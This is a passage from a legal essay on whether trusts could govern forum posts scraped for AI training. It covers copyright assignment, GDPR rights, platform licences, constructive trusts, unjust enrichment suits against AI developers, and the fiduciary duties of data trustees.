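CopyrightUser's *The Two Heads* explains that the author of a text is the person who creates it. The 12 posters are not joint authors of the thread, because their posts are clearly separate. But if two of them drafted a guide together and nobody could separate their contributions, they would own its copyright jointly.

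Section 173 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 requires every joint owner of a work to agree before anyone can license it. In *Cescinsky v George Routledge* (1916), the court held that an owner who had not consented could get an injunction against the other owner or the supposed licensee. Joint owners ordinarily hold separate shares, so one of them can put her share in trust without the other. The trustees could then stop a developer from relying on the other owner's permission alone, but they would need that owner's agreement to license the work, so a trust with many such shares could block licences much more easily than it could grant them.

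### Access, erasure and portability

Delacroix and Lawrence's plan depends mainly on data protection rights, but they concede that people cannot currently mandate a trustee to exercise the most useful ones. A mandate authorizes someone to exercise another person's rights without transferring them. Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a person mandate certain non-profit bodies, but only for the matters in the first three rows of this table and, in some countries, the fourth.

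| Right | GDPR article | Does Article 80(1) cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the regulator | 77 | Yes |
| Court action against the regulator | 78 | Yes |
| Court action against an organisation that uses the data | 79 | Yes |
| Compensation | 82 | Where national law provides for it |
| Access to the data | 15 | No |
| Erasure | 17 | No |
| Portability | 20 | No |

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a person appoint a body to complain that a company ignored a request for erasure, but it gives no right to have that body make the request. Delacroix and Lawrence think that national legislation could fill this gap without breaching EU law, since companies would have the same duties and only the sender of the request would change. They add that the same difficulty would arise if the body were a company or a contractual scheme instead of a trust.

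The UK lets people authorise a body to claim compensation for them, but section 187 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires that body to spend its income on charitable or public purposes. A trust that passed licence fees to contributors would probably not qualify, so it might need a separate charity to bring its members' complaints.

In practice, people can use representatives more freely than Article 80(1) provides. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), confirms in *Asking someone to act on your behalf* that the UK GDPR gives people no specific right to appoint someone to deal with an organisation for them, but the ICO expects organisations to accept a properly appointed representative in most circumstances. Under the ICO's *Right of access* (2025), a friend, solicitor or online portal can request access to a person's data with evidence of authority, such as a signed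 letter. In most cases, the organisation should then reply to the representative.

Trustees could work with that, although the guidance seems to be written for single requests. Under the guidance, organisations may accept an electronically signed letter if the signature is recent and nobody has already used it to obtain information about the person. Trustees who wanted to question 50 developers every year might have to keep asking their members for new signatures. An organisation can also disregard a request sent through a portal if it would have to pay a fee or sign up for a service to read it.

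Proving identity is another obstacle. The developer's copy of the thread may show only a username, and perhaps only the forum platform can confirm that the username belongs to the person who signed the letter.

The EU position is similar. Ireland's Data Protection Commission considers it reasonable to comply with a request from a person's own solicitor (*Can anyone else make an access request on my behalf*). Arthur Cox's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Data Subject Access Requests (DSARs)* summarises draft guidance from the EU's data protection regulators, under which a company must check a portal's authority to act for someone but may send its reply directly to that person. Trustees who hoped to compare thousands of replies would then have to ask each member to forward theirs. Separate EU rules on data intermediaries let services help people use their rights, but the rights are not transferred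 to the service.

A recent ruling may give developers another ground for refusing access requests. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) concerned a man in Austria who signed up for the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, and asked for access to his data 13 days later. The court held that a company may refuse even a first request if the person made it solely to claim compensation later. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive*, the company has to prove abusive intent, and that intent matters more than the number of requests.

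Trustees would face little legal risk if they asked what data a developer held in order to decide whether to demand its erasure. Mass requests meant only to burden a developer until it paid would be riskier. The ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

Even where a developer accepts such requests, the trustees act as agents. The right still belongs to the contributor, who can withdraw their authority or send a contradictory request. The University of Birmingham's *Birmingham Law School researcher contributes to joint report on data trusts* describes a 2021 report by the UK AI Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The report's definition of a data trust allows people to pool the beneficial interest in their data rights instead of the rights themselves. This is the *Don King* method, in which each contributor is trustee of their own rights.

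A contributor who held her data protection right to erasure in trust for everyone's benefit might have to ask the group before deleting an embarrassing post of her own. A court would probably be reluctant to enforce a trust that left her with less control over her personal information than people who never joined have.

The rights also fit scraped text poorly. Portability covers only data that a person has provided to an organisation and that the organisation uses with their consent or under a contract with them. The forum's members have a contract with the platform but not with a developer whose crawler copied the page, so trustees could use portability to obtain posts from the platform but not from the developer. The right to erasure is wider but has exceptions, including one for organisations with an overriding legitimate reason to keep using the data.

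### What the platform has already licensed

Nearly every contributor to a large website has already given the platform a licence. Under the 1988 Act, a licence from a copyright owner binds anyone who later acquires the copyright, except a buyer in good faith who did not know about the licence and had no reason to. Trustees who received the copyright as a gift would not be buyers, and any trustee who took forum posts would know that forums have terms. The trustees would therefore take the copyright in each post subject to the platform's licence.

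How much that leaves them depends on the licence's wording. A licence that only lets the platform display posts on its own site would leave the trustees free to bargain with developers. Many platforms require much broader licences. Reddit's user agreement gives the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence that it can pass on to others. In February 2024 Reuters reported that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content to train AI models. According to Reddit's share prospectus that month, the site had more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments, so the fee came to about a third of a cent per item per year. The deal gave the people who wrote them no share.

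If Reddit's users transferred their copyrights to a trust, Google's permission would continue. The trustees could still negotiate with a developer that had copied the site without a licence, if the law required one. But the developers that have shown they will pay for this text can buy it from the platform in a single contract. Trustees who represented a small fraction of the users could not offer anything comparable.

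If someone assigned her future copyright to trustees before opening a forum account, she would have no copyright in her new posts to license to the platform. She would probably also break the platform's terms, which usually require members to confirm that they have the rights they are licensing, and the platform could close her account. Existing members usually cannot avoid the platform's licence this way, because the licence they gave for future posts when they registered also binds the trustees.

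### Three of the twelve join

Suppose Priya, Tom and Grace join a trust and sign its form assigning all the copyright they own in the forum thread. They wrote 11 of the 40 posts between them. Four of the 11 are replies too short for copyright. Tom wrote two others in the course of his job. Grace drafted one with Owen, another member, who has not joined. That leaves four posts that Priya or Tom wrote alone and in their own time, one of which contains the quoted news article.

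| What the three bring | What the trustees hold |
|---|---|
| Four posts by Priya and Tom | The copyright, but not in the quoted article |
| The post by Grace and Owen | Grace's share, which lets the trustees refuse a licence but not grant one |
| Tom's two posts for his employer | Nothing |
| Four short replies | Nothing |
| Contractual claims against the platform | The claims, if the site terms allow members to transfer them |
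| Access and erasure rights | Nothing on trust; they can send requests if each member authorises them |
| Portability rights | Nothing on trust; with authority, they can send requests to the platform |

The trustees get no rights from the other nine posters. They also cannot ask for the nurse's name to be erased on her behalf, because she has not authorised them and nobody in the thread can give that authority for her.

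If the four posts average 200 tokens, the trustees can license up to 800 of the thread's 4,000 tokens, minus the words of the article. But if the site terms let the platform sublicense posts for training, a developer can get permission for those tokens from the platform without contacting the trustees.

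## Whether a trust can arise over text taken without consent

Nine of the forum thread's 12 contributors never joined the trust, and the nurse had written nothing she could contribute to it. A trust over the whole thread would therefore have to arise without the agreement of most of the people it concerned. The developer could declare itself trustee of the text it had scraped, or a court could hold that it was already a trustee by law.

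Beneficiaries do not have to agree to a trust, or even know about it. The flat buyer's mother could give the solicitor £60,000 to hold for her daughter without telling her. The trust would be valid from the start, though the daughter could refuse the gift when she learned of it. The mother could not, however, create a trust of money that already belonged to her daughter. Similarly, a developer could make contributors beneficiaries without asking them, but only the contributors can put their own rights in trust.

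### A developer that declares itself trustee

Suppose a developer signs a deed stating that it holds its training corpus on trust for everyone who wrote the text. The developer does not have to transfer anything, because it keeps the property and changes only the terms on which it holds it. Medley could likewise have declared himself trustee of his bank shares in *Milroy v Lord*. The wording must show that the developer means to bind itself, so a blog post calling the company a steward of human knowledge would not be enough.

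The deed can cover only specific rights that the developer has, which is the main requirement McFarlane identifies in his Oxford Law Blogs post. The developer has the disks that hold its copies. It may also have a database right in the finished corpus and contracts with publishers or platforms that supply it with text.

The contributors' copyrights are not among these rights. Delacroix and Lawrence say trustees should refuse data that a settlor has merely "captured" with its own device, and a crawler is clearly such a device.

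The deed would not affect anyone's claims against the developer either. If the copying infringed Priya's copyright, she could still sue after the developer signed. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, she could also ask a court to make the developer hand over the infringing copies and then to order their destruction, so the trust could lose part of its property to one of its beneficiaries.

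The developer might offer contributors money from the trust if they gave up their claims. Anyone who accepted would be agreeing to a settlement, so the developer would still need their consent.

Common Crawl, the corpus builder and the developer could also each declare a trust over their own copy of the thread, on different terms, and all three trusts could be valid.

A self-declared trust would be most useful if it covered money. If a developer put £10 million in trust for contributors, it could not take the money back when its plans changed, and its creditors could not normally reach the money if the developer failed. But such a trust would not have to include any text.

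### Edwards's implied trust

Edwards came closer to a trust that exists whatever the collector wants. In *The Problem with Privacy* (2004), which is about online shopping and browsing, she compared consumers and the companies that collect their data with the parties to a trust. She also proposed a "privacy tax" on the profits of companies that collect or process data, borrowing from William Fisher's plan to pay copyright holders for music shared as MP3 files. The tax would compensate people for identified privacy harms without their having to prove fault, and would also pay for enforcement and privacy software.

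Delacroix and Lawrence interpret Edwards's proposal as an implied trust, which arises whenever people share personal data with a company and makes the company their trustee. Edwards foresaw an "administrative headache" in which millions of people would have claims on millions of trusts, one for each collector.

Delacroix and Lawrence mainly object that a company cannot be loyal to these people while its directors try to earn as much as they can from the data for shareholders. A fiduciary may charge for the work, as doctors and lawyers do, but a doctor who owns shares in a drug company should not profit from the prescriptions she writes. They raise the same objection to the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to treat online companies as "information fiduciaries". Balkin wanted the companies' duties to be "not too broad", because broader duties might prevent them from making any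 money from the data. Other American scholars think legislation could manage the conflict. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2020) proposes a duty of loyalty in US privacy law that would restrict self-dealing by companies, but this would be a regulatory duty and would not make the companies trustees.

The loyalty objection is convincing against leaving a developer in charge of the corpus for years as the contributors' trustee. It is weaker against imposed trusts in general, because courts often impose them on people who have been disloyal. If the flat buyer's solicitor takes a secret commission, for example, the court orders him to hand the money over to her, not to invest it on her behalf.

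Training text poses a more basic difficulty, because Edwards's trust arises when people share data with a collector. The 12 contributors shared their posts with the forum, but the nurse shared nothing. The trust would therefore bind the forum but not the developer that scraped it. A tax on developers' profits would avoid this problem, and Parliament could impose one without a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence suspect that the trust in Edwards's scheme serves mainly to justify the tax.

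### What English courts require

The leading English case on imposed trusts is *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996). In June 1987 a German bank paid Islington council £2.5 million under an interest-rate swap, a contract in which two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum. Courts later decided that councils had no power to make such contracts, so this one was void. The council accepted that it owed the bank the balance of about £1.15 million. The bank also wanted compound interest, which depended on whether the council had been a trustee of the money.

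In Westdeutsche v Islington, a majority of the House of Lords said that the council had not held on trust the £2.5 million a bank paid it under a void interest rate swap. Lord Browne-Wilkinson explained that a trust needs identifiable property and a holder whose conscience is affected, which cannot happen until the holder knows the relevant facts. The council had mixed the bank's money with its own in an account that went overdrawn the same month, so nobody could identify the bank's money after that. A court first declared such contracts void more than two years later, so the money was no longer identifiable by the time the council knew of the problem.

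A developer could have the necessary knowledge as soon as Priya wrote to complain. Identifying the trust property would be harder. The copy of the thread is easy to find, but the disk it is on belongs to the developer. The model was trained on trillions of tokens, and nobody can identify the part of it that came from 40 forum posts.

The bank argued for a resulting trust, which returns the benefit of property to the person who provided it. Lord Browne-Wilkinson recognised two situations in which one arises. In the first, someone transfers property for nothing, or pays for property that goes into another person's name, without intending a gift. In the second, someone sets up an express trust that does not dispose of the whole benefit, for instance because the only beneficiary has died. In both situations somebody has handed over property or paid for it, and the contributors did neither when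 a crawler copied the page.

The bank also claimed that it had kept the beneficial interest when it paid the money over. Lord Browne-Wilkinson replied that an outright owner has no separate beneficial interest to keep. A contributor who has not assigned her copyright still owns it outright, so the developer cannot be holding a separate interest in it for her.

A constructive trust depends on unconscionable conduct, and many of the cases involve a breach of fiduciary duty. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), an agent for the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel took a €10 million commission from the seller, and the Supreme Court held that the agent held the commission on trust for the buyers. But the agent had undertaken to act for the buyers, whereas a developer has given no undertaking to the people whose pages it scrapes. Even direct dealings did not create a fiduciary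 duty in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), where the same court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers owed them no such duty, because each side was looking after its own interests.

Breach of confidence can also lead to a constructive trust. In *Magical Marking v Holly* (2008), a company director had taken part in a raid to copy the company's electronic records, and the judge held that the copied information and documents were subject to a trust. In the *Spycatcher* case, about the memoirs of the former MI5 officer Peter Wright, several judges suggested that the copyright might belong in equity to the Crown, although the Crown never claimed it. Both men owed duties because of their jobs, and the information was secret, unlike posts on a public forum. A case in which an employee leaked members' private messages to a developer would be much closer to these two.

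### Why infringement does not create a trust

Copyright owners can already claim an infringer's profits, but only as a debt. A trust would make the money theirs, which matters most when the infringer cannot pay everybody. Suppose a developer has £10 million left and debts of £100 million, including £1 million owed to copyright owners. As ordinary creditors, the copyright owners would receive £100,000. If the developer held £1 million on trust for them, they would receive all of it before the other creditors got anything.

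In *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp & Ors v Harris & Ors* (2013), film studios alleged that David Harris ran Newzbin2, a website that existed to give its users pirated films. A court had already frozen his assets and those of companies linked to him. The studios then asked Mr Justice Newey for an injunction that treated the assets as the proceeds of infringement and therefore as the studios' own property. At that stage they needed only to show that they had a serious argument, but the judge refused because he thought it clear that copyright owners do not own the proceeds of infringement.

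The studios compared infringement to theft. In *Westdeutsche*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson had accepted that a thief holds stolen money on constructive trust for its owner. Mr Justice Newey replied that the owner of stolen coins loses title to them once they are mixed with others, whereas a copyright owner keeps the copyright. He considered an infringer more like a trespasser. If a market trader sets up a stall on someone's land without permission and sells pirated DVDs, the landowner may claim payment for the use of the land but does not own the takings. The judge saw no reason to give the films' copyright owner a better claim than the landowner.

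He was also concerned about the size of the claim. The trust would cover everything the infringer received, with no deduction for costs, even if the infringer had not known about the copyright. Fear of such a claim could discourage people from starting a business with even a small risk of infringement. The Copyright Act 1956 had treated infringing copies as the copyright owner's property, which let owners claim the full value of those copies. Parliament abolished that rule in 1988 after widespread criticism.

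His concern about size applies even more strongly to a training corpus. If infringement gave each author a claim to all the proceeds, millions of authors would claim the same revenue.

To answer the studios' argument from *Spycatcher*, the judge relied partly on *Lister v Stubbs* (1890), a decision about bribes that the Supreme Court has since overruled in *FHR*. But he also gave other answers, and his comparison with trespass did not depend on *Lister*. *FHR* strengthened the position of people whose own agents had betrayed them, which does not help somebody whose copyright a stranger has infringed.

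### The case for a wider rule

Mr Justice Newey did accept that someone can hold a copyright on constructive trust. Contributors could therefore claim only the new rights that the developer acquired by copying their text, such as a database right in the corpus, and not its revenue.

An Australian case, *Australian Broadcasting Corporation v Lenah Game Meats* (2001), gives some support for that. Intruders had hidden cameras in a possum-processing plant, and four judges suggested that people who make a film unlawfully might hold its copyright on trust for the person they wronged. IPwars' *Property in the proceeds of infringement* (2013) argues that such a trustee might then have to hand over what the film earned, which would restore much of what the studios wanted. But the plant owner had not claimed the copyright, so the court did not hear argument on the point. The film also had one obvious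 claimant, whereas a database right in a corpus would have to be shared among millions.

Australian courts can also award a constructive trust as a discretionary remedy. In *Westdeutsche*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson contrasted this remedial trust with the usual English constructive trust, which arises automatically from the facts and which a court merely recognises. A court can adjust a remedial trust to protect creditors and other innocent people. Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought remedial trusts might be a better solution than extending resulting trusts, but he left for a future case the question of whether England should adopt them, as the United States and Canada have. English courts have not done so.

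Canada has the best precedent for contributors. In *Lac Minerals v International Corona Resources* (1989), Corona, a small mining company, showed Lac, a larger one, confidential drilling results that suggested there was gold under a neighbour's land. Corona was trying to buy the land, but Lac bought it instead and built a mine. The Supreme Court imposed a constructive trust, ordering Lac to hand over the mine in return for about C$154 million, the value of its improvements. Only two of the five judges thought that Lac had owed Corona a fiduciary duty, but all five found that it had misused confidential information, and three supported the constructive trust.

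The court gave Corona the mine even though Corona had never owned the land. This weakens any argument that contributors must fail because they never owned the model. However, Corona would have bought one identifiable piece of land if Lac had not misused Corona's drilling results, whereas none of the 12 contributors would have built a language model if the developer had left their thread alone. In *Moore v Sweet* (2018), the same court said that a person claiming a trust for unjust enrichment must show that money would be an inadequate remedy and that the property is linked to what they contributed. Contributors would struggle to show either against a solvent developer.

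American courts have extended trusts furthest where someone broke a duty. In *Snepp v United States* (1980), a former CIA officer published a book without the agency review he had promised to obtain. The Supreme Court imposed a constructive trust on his profits for the government, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

### Recent claims against developers

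Contributors who have no relationship with a developer have to rely on unjust enrichment, the rule that someone who gains unfairly at another's expense must give back the benefit. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data*, argue that it suits training data because claimants don't have to prove that the developer committed a separate legal wrong. They ask whether the developer gained, whether the gain was at the data owner's expense, whether it was unjust, and whether the developer has a defence. They point to the money a developer saves by not paying for data as the gain, and to the licence fees that owners lose as the expense. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, likewise apply unjust enrichment to training and distinguish it from wrongful enrichment.

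The claimants in *J.L. v Alphabet*, filed in California in 2023, said that Google had trained on their personal information and copyright works. They asked for restitution, the company's profits or a constructive trust. Li and Lee think it is unclear whether courts will accept such claims.

American claimants face another obstacle because federal copyright law often pre-empts (overrides) state-law claims about copying. In *Millette v OpenAI* (2024), the claimant tried to avoid this by suing for unjust enrichment alone. Three authors who sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2025 added unjust enrichment and conversion to their copyright claims, according to Mishcon de Reya. The publisher Ziff Davis also pleaded unjust enrichment against OpenAI. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) describes the publisher's allegation that OpenAI's crawler ignored its robots.txt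 files.

Reddit had more success on pre-emption. It sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of contract, unjust enrichment and interference with its property, among other things. A federal court held that federal copyright law did not pre-empt these claims and that they could continue in state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims*. But the claimant is the platform, and nothing in these claims would require it to share any money it wins with the people who wrote the posts.

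In November 2024 several Canadian news organisations sued OpenAI in Ontario, where *Lac Minerals* is binding. A year later the court held that it had jurisdiction over their claims, which include unjust enrichment, according to Barry Sookman's *OpenAI Toronto Star jurisdiction decision* (2025). The court did not decide whether the alleged copying fell within the territorial scope of Canadian copyright law. The news organisations sought punitive damages, OpenAI's profits and a ban on further use of their articles, according to Engadget's *Canadian news organizations sue OpenAI for ChatGPT copyright infringement*, and a court can grant all of these without finding a trust.

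Li and Lee note that English law lets a copyright owner claim for unjust enrichment as well as infringement. But a successful English claim for unjust enrichment does not necessarily create a trust. In *Westdeutsche*, the bank was entitled to its money back, but only as a debt.

### Missing authors and people who wrote nothing

Authors who can be found and still own their copyright need an imposed trust least. They can already license the copyright, sue over it or assign it to trustees of their choice. A trust run by the developer would give them a trustee they had not chosen and might add very little to those powers.

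Suppose that another of the 12 used the name boilerdave47, last posted in 2009 and gave an email address that no longer works. If nobody can discover who he is by reasonable inquiry, the copyright in his posts will last until the end of 2079. He may have died and left it to relatives who have never heard of the forum. If he died without a will or close relatives, it belongs to the Crown. Trustees cannot take over the copyright just because nobody can find the owner.

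A developer could set money aside on trust for a lost forum user such as boilerdave47 in case he came back, but it would still not have his permission to copy his posts. Once an applicant has searched diligently for each missing owner, the UK government can license the works, but only for use in the UK and for up to seven years at a time. This gives the applicant permission but does not put the copyright in trust, and a separate search for every lost forum user would cost far more than the posts are worth. Porcaro suggests that owners could place rights in old software and other digital works in trust in advance, so that libraries and scholars would not have to track them down later, but it is too late for boilerdave47 to do that.

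The nurse is in a different position because she has no copyright. She may never learn that the developer has her name. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that the GDPR lets an organisation that obtained people's data indirectly avoid contacting them if doing so would take disproportionate effort. In the American case *P.M. v OpenAI*, the claimants argued that internet users have a property interest in their personal information. An English court would probably reject that argument because English law does not regard information as property. If a colleague had posted private facts about her health, the nurse could seek damages or an order to stop their further use, but neither remedy would make the developer her trustee.

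Contributors' consent can also affect people their text never mentions. Porcaro gives the example of a registry of patients who share a chronic illness. A model built from their records could affect how doctors, employers or insurers treat other people with the same illness, including people who refused to join the registry or had never heard of it.

### What a later opt-in can repair

Under English law, if an agent makes a contract for somebody without authority, that person can ratify it afterwards, and the law then treats the agent as having had authority from the start. The House of Lords held in *Keighley, Maxsted v Durant* (1901) that this is possible only if the agent claimed at the time to be acting for someone else. A crawler copies pages for its operator, so the contributors have nothing to ratify. If a self-declared trustee had licensed the thread to a developer in the contributors'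 names, each contributor might be able to ratify the licence for her own posts.

A contributor who joins late can achieve much of the same result through ordinary agreements, but only for her own rights.

| What somebody wants | Can Grace provide it by opting in later? |
|---|---|
| Permission to use the posts she wrote alone from now on | Yes, by a licence or an assignment |
| An end to her own claims for past copying | Yes, if she agrees to release them |
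| Power for trustees to sue over past copying | Yes, if her assignment says so, but usually only for copying in the last six years |
| Permission to use the post she wrote with Owen | No, Owen must agree too |
| An end to the newspaper's or the nurse's claims | No |
| Consent to past use of her personal data | No, data protection law requires consent before the use begins |
| A trust of her copyright that began when the crawler visited | No, it begins when she transfers the copyright or declares a trust herself |

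A trustee must tell a beneficiary everything relevant before she releases a claim against it, so a developer that had declared itself trustee might have to disclose what it copied, how it used the text and what it earned. A developer that had never become her trustee could usually negotiate a release while disclosing much less.

Silence would not count as opting in, because an assignment of copyright needs a signature. Suppose the trustees emailed all 12 contributors to say that their copyright would pass to the trust unless they objected within 30 days. If nine ignored the email, those nine would still own their copyright after the deadline.

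## What the trustees would owe

A contributor who assigns her copyright to trustees can no longer decide who may copy her posts. The law then protects her mainly through the duties the trustees owe her. Suppose 50,000 members of the forum have followed Priya, Tom and Grace into the trust. The trustees are a solicitor, a retired forum moderator and Amina, a university researcher who studies language models. They hold the members' copyrights, keep a clean copy of the members' posts, license both to developers and divide the fees among the members.

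### Loyalty

The usual definition of a fiduciary comes from *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1998), which legalguide.ie's *Constructive Trusts II* reproduces. Lord Justice Millett described a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another person in circumstances that create a relationship of trust and confidence. The fiduciary owes that person "single-minded loyalty". The fiduciary must act in good faith, avoid conflicts of interest, make no unauthorised profit, and get that person's informed consent before acting for anyone else's benefit.

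Carelessness is a different wrong from disloyalty. The solicitor in *Mothew* wrongly told a building society that its borrowers were not taking out a second loan. The court held that he might have been negligent but had not been disloyal. Trustees who honestly but carelessly accept a bad offer for the members' posts would not be disloyal either, but they may have to make good the members' loss.

The rule against profit goes back to *Keech v Sandford* (1726), in which a trustee held a lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease himself. The Lord Chancellor made him give it up anyway. If trustees could keep a lease whenever the landlord turned the beneficiary down, they would have little reason to press for renewal.

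*Boardman v Phipps* treats the rule against unauthorised profit as part of the wider rule against conflicts of interest. The solicitor in that case had acted honestly, the trust had no money to buy the shares he bought, and his work raised the value of the trust's own shares. He still had to account for his profit, though the court allowed him generous payment for his work.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), company directors who had diverted a business opportunity to themselves argued for a softer rule, under which a fiduciary would keep any profit that they could have made without breaching a duty. All seven justices rejected the appeal. Lord Briggs, with three others, said that such profits belong to the fiduciary's principal from the moment they arise, and that the certainty of losing them deters disloyalty. LawTeacher's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* quotes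 his view that the duty to account "exists in its own right". Lord Leggatt disagreed with this reasoning, and would have asked whether the fiduciary had misused the principal's property, information or opportunities.

Suppose Amina, while negotiating for the trust, learns that a developer badly wants recorded conversations about home repairs. She starts a company to record and sell them, which the trust has neither the money nor the power to do. She would probably have to hand over her profit, less an allowance for her work. This would probably be true even under Lord Leggatt's approach, because she used what she had learned as a trustee.

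Many data trustees would be technologists who had never heard of *Keech*. According to Latham & Watkins' *No causation defence for self interested fiduciaries* (2025), Lord Briggs responded to complaints that the rule is harsh by suggesting better training for people who take on fiduciary roles.

### A trustee with a research grant

A more likely problem is that a developer seeking a licence gives Amina's university £400,000 for her research. The money pays for two assistants and helps her career, though none of it goes to her personally. In *Boardman*, Lord Upjohn asked whether a reasonable person would see a "real sensible possibility of conflict", and here a reasonable person plainly would. He dissented on the result, but later courts have used his test.

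If the grant began before Amina became a trustee, she did not obtain it through her position, so she has no profit to hand over. The conflict remains, and it becomes acute when the trust starts negotiating with her funder. If the developer gave the grant as a reward for a licence, it looks much more like the hotel agent's secret commission in *FHR*.

Amina could leave the room when the trustees discuss that developer, but the members would then lose the advice of the only trustee who understands how models are trained. Her abstention also does not resolve the conflict unless the deed or the members permit the arrangement. It is hardly practical to get informed consent from 50,000 people, so the deed should state in advance which outside interests a trustee may have, what she must disclose and when she must abstain. Without such a clause, she should give up either the grant or the trusteeship.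 Even if she resigned, she could not keep a later profit made from her former position.

### Care, delegation and accounts

Section 1 of the Trustee Act 2000 requires trustees to use reasonable care and skill, with a higher standard for a trustee who has or claims special knowledge. This duty applies to investment, among other functions, and trustees must normally take proper advice before they invest, as the High Court explained in *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022). It is unclear whether the Act's duty covers copyright licensing. If it does not, the trustees must take the care that an ordinary prudent businessperson would take, an older standard from *Speight v Gaunt* (1883).

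Both standards would require the trustees to find out whether a developer can pay, how it will store the posts and whether its models tend to reproduce text word for word. A court would expect more of the solicitor on the wording of the licence and more of Amina on whether the models reproduce text.

The trustees can employ agents, but the 2000 Act does not let trustees of a private trust delegate decisions about how to distribute its assets. They could pay a firm to calculate 50,000 shares and send out the money, but they would have to choose the formula themselves unless the deed contained one. The Act also stops them from appointing a beneficiary as their agent, so a forum member who was a machine-learning engineer could not negotiate for the trust unless the deed gave the trustees a wider power. An agent who manages trust property needs a written agreement and written policy to follow,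 and the trustees must keep the arrangement under review.

Trustees must also make their own decisions. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), trustees had for years signed whatever the settlor put in front of them, often without reading it. The judge set aside their decisions because the trustees had never really considered them. Data trustees who approved a developer's filtering rules without reading them could have their approval set aside for the same reason.

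Beneficiaries may see the trust accounts even if they are not yet due any money, according to *Armitage v Nurse*. For a corpus, the accounts would need to connect each fee to the posts it paid for. If members wrote 200 posts each on average, the trustees would need records for 10 million posts, covering who wrote each one, when the copyright passed to the trust and which licences included it. The trustees would also need reports from developers, because a developer removing near-copies from its corpus may discard the trust's copy of a post and keep another, and the trustees cannot discover this from their own files.

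### An offer for an exclusive licence

A developer offers the trustees £600,000 for a five-year exclusive licence. Three other developers would each pay £50,000 a year for an ordinary licence, which comes to £750,000 over the five years if they all stay.

The trustees must first check the deed, because they have to obey its terms. If it allows only non-exclusive licences, they must refuse the offer, and good intentions or expert advice would not make acceptance lawful. If it allows both kinds, they have to compare them. Money paid at once might be worth more than promises from three companies that could cancel or fail. But an exclusive licence would prevent the trustees from giving a university free access, which some members may value.

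The trustees also cannot sell rights they do not hold. The forum platform already has a licence to use the posts, and perhaps to license them to others. If the trustees promised the developer that nobody else could train on the posts, they could immediately be in breach of contract.

Trustees must still look for the best deal after informally promising to sell to one bidder. In *Buttle v Saunders* (1950), trustees had orally agreed to sell property and felt honour-bound to refuse a later, higher offer. The judge held that their duty to the beneficiaries came first, though he accepted that trustees may sometimes be prudent to choose a certain sale over a higher but riskier offer.

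Trustees can ask a court to confirm that an especially important decision is a proper use of their powers, though the decision remains theirs. According to *Butler-Sloss*, if the court approves, beneficiaries can no longer challenge the decision, and the trustees may take the resulting costs from the trust fund. Trustees still use this procedure regularly, as in *Cator v Thynn* (2026), where they sought the High Court's approval for a payment to a beneficiary. But it is expensive, and in *Butler-Sloss* the regulator was concerned about the charities' legal costs. Trustees deciding on a £600,000 licence might do better to take advice and write down their reasons.

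### Members who want money and members who refuse it

Suppose 30,000 members want fees and 20,000 want no commercial use of their posts. *Cowan v Scargill* (1984) requires trustees to act in the beneficiaries' best interests while "holding the scales impartially" between different classes of them. Impartial trustees may still treat those classes unequally. In *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld a decision to spend a pension fund's surplus on working members and give nothing extra to pensioners, because the trustees had considered both groups and had proper reasons for their choice.

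Copyright allows the trustees to license some posts without the others, so they could license the posts of the 30,000 and pay the fees only to those members. This would be better than simply holding a vote and following the majority, which the trustees should do only if the deed makes the vote binding. The deed would have to allow selective licensing, and it would work best if each member chose when joining. Posts whose co-authors disagreed would be left out.

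If the deed puts every post and every fee into a single pool, the trustees cannot satisfy both the beneficiaries who object to licensing on principle and those who want the income. The trustees then need to know whether the law allows them to put the objectors' principles first.

### May trustees put other aims above income?

*Cowan* concerned the mineworkers' pension scheme. Half its trustees came from the National Union of Mineworkers, including the union's president, Arthur Scargill. The union's trustees blocked an investment plan because it increased overseas investment and included energy companies that competed with coal. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, held that trustees of a trust set up to provide financial benefits must seek the best financial return. He accepted that beneficiaries might occasionally prefer a smaller return for moral reasons, but thought such cases would be rare.

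Lawyers have since criticised the decision. *Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* notes the argument that the decision had no authority to support it, and that the Law Commission suggested it could be disregarded. *The shortform best interests duty* (2018) argues that a literal duty to act in people's best interests is too imprecise to work. The Law Commission proposed a more usable test for pension trustees, which Supreme Court justices have approved. It lets trustees act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think the members share it and there is no significant risk of financial detriment.

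The 20,000 members' objection would fail the first half of that test, since most members disagree with it. The Law Commission thought that when members are divided, trustees should generally concentrate on money.

Charity trustees have more freedom. In *Butler-Sloss*, two environmental charities wanted to exclude investments that did not fit the goals of the Paris climate agreement, which ruled out a large part of the market. Their advisers thought they could still earn 4% a year above inflation. Mr Justice Michael Green approved the policy. He held that where an investment may conflict with a charity's purposes, the trustees must weigh how likely and how serious the conflict is against the likely financial effect of avoiding it. If they do this properly, their decision stands even if a judge would have made a different one.

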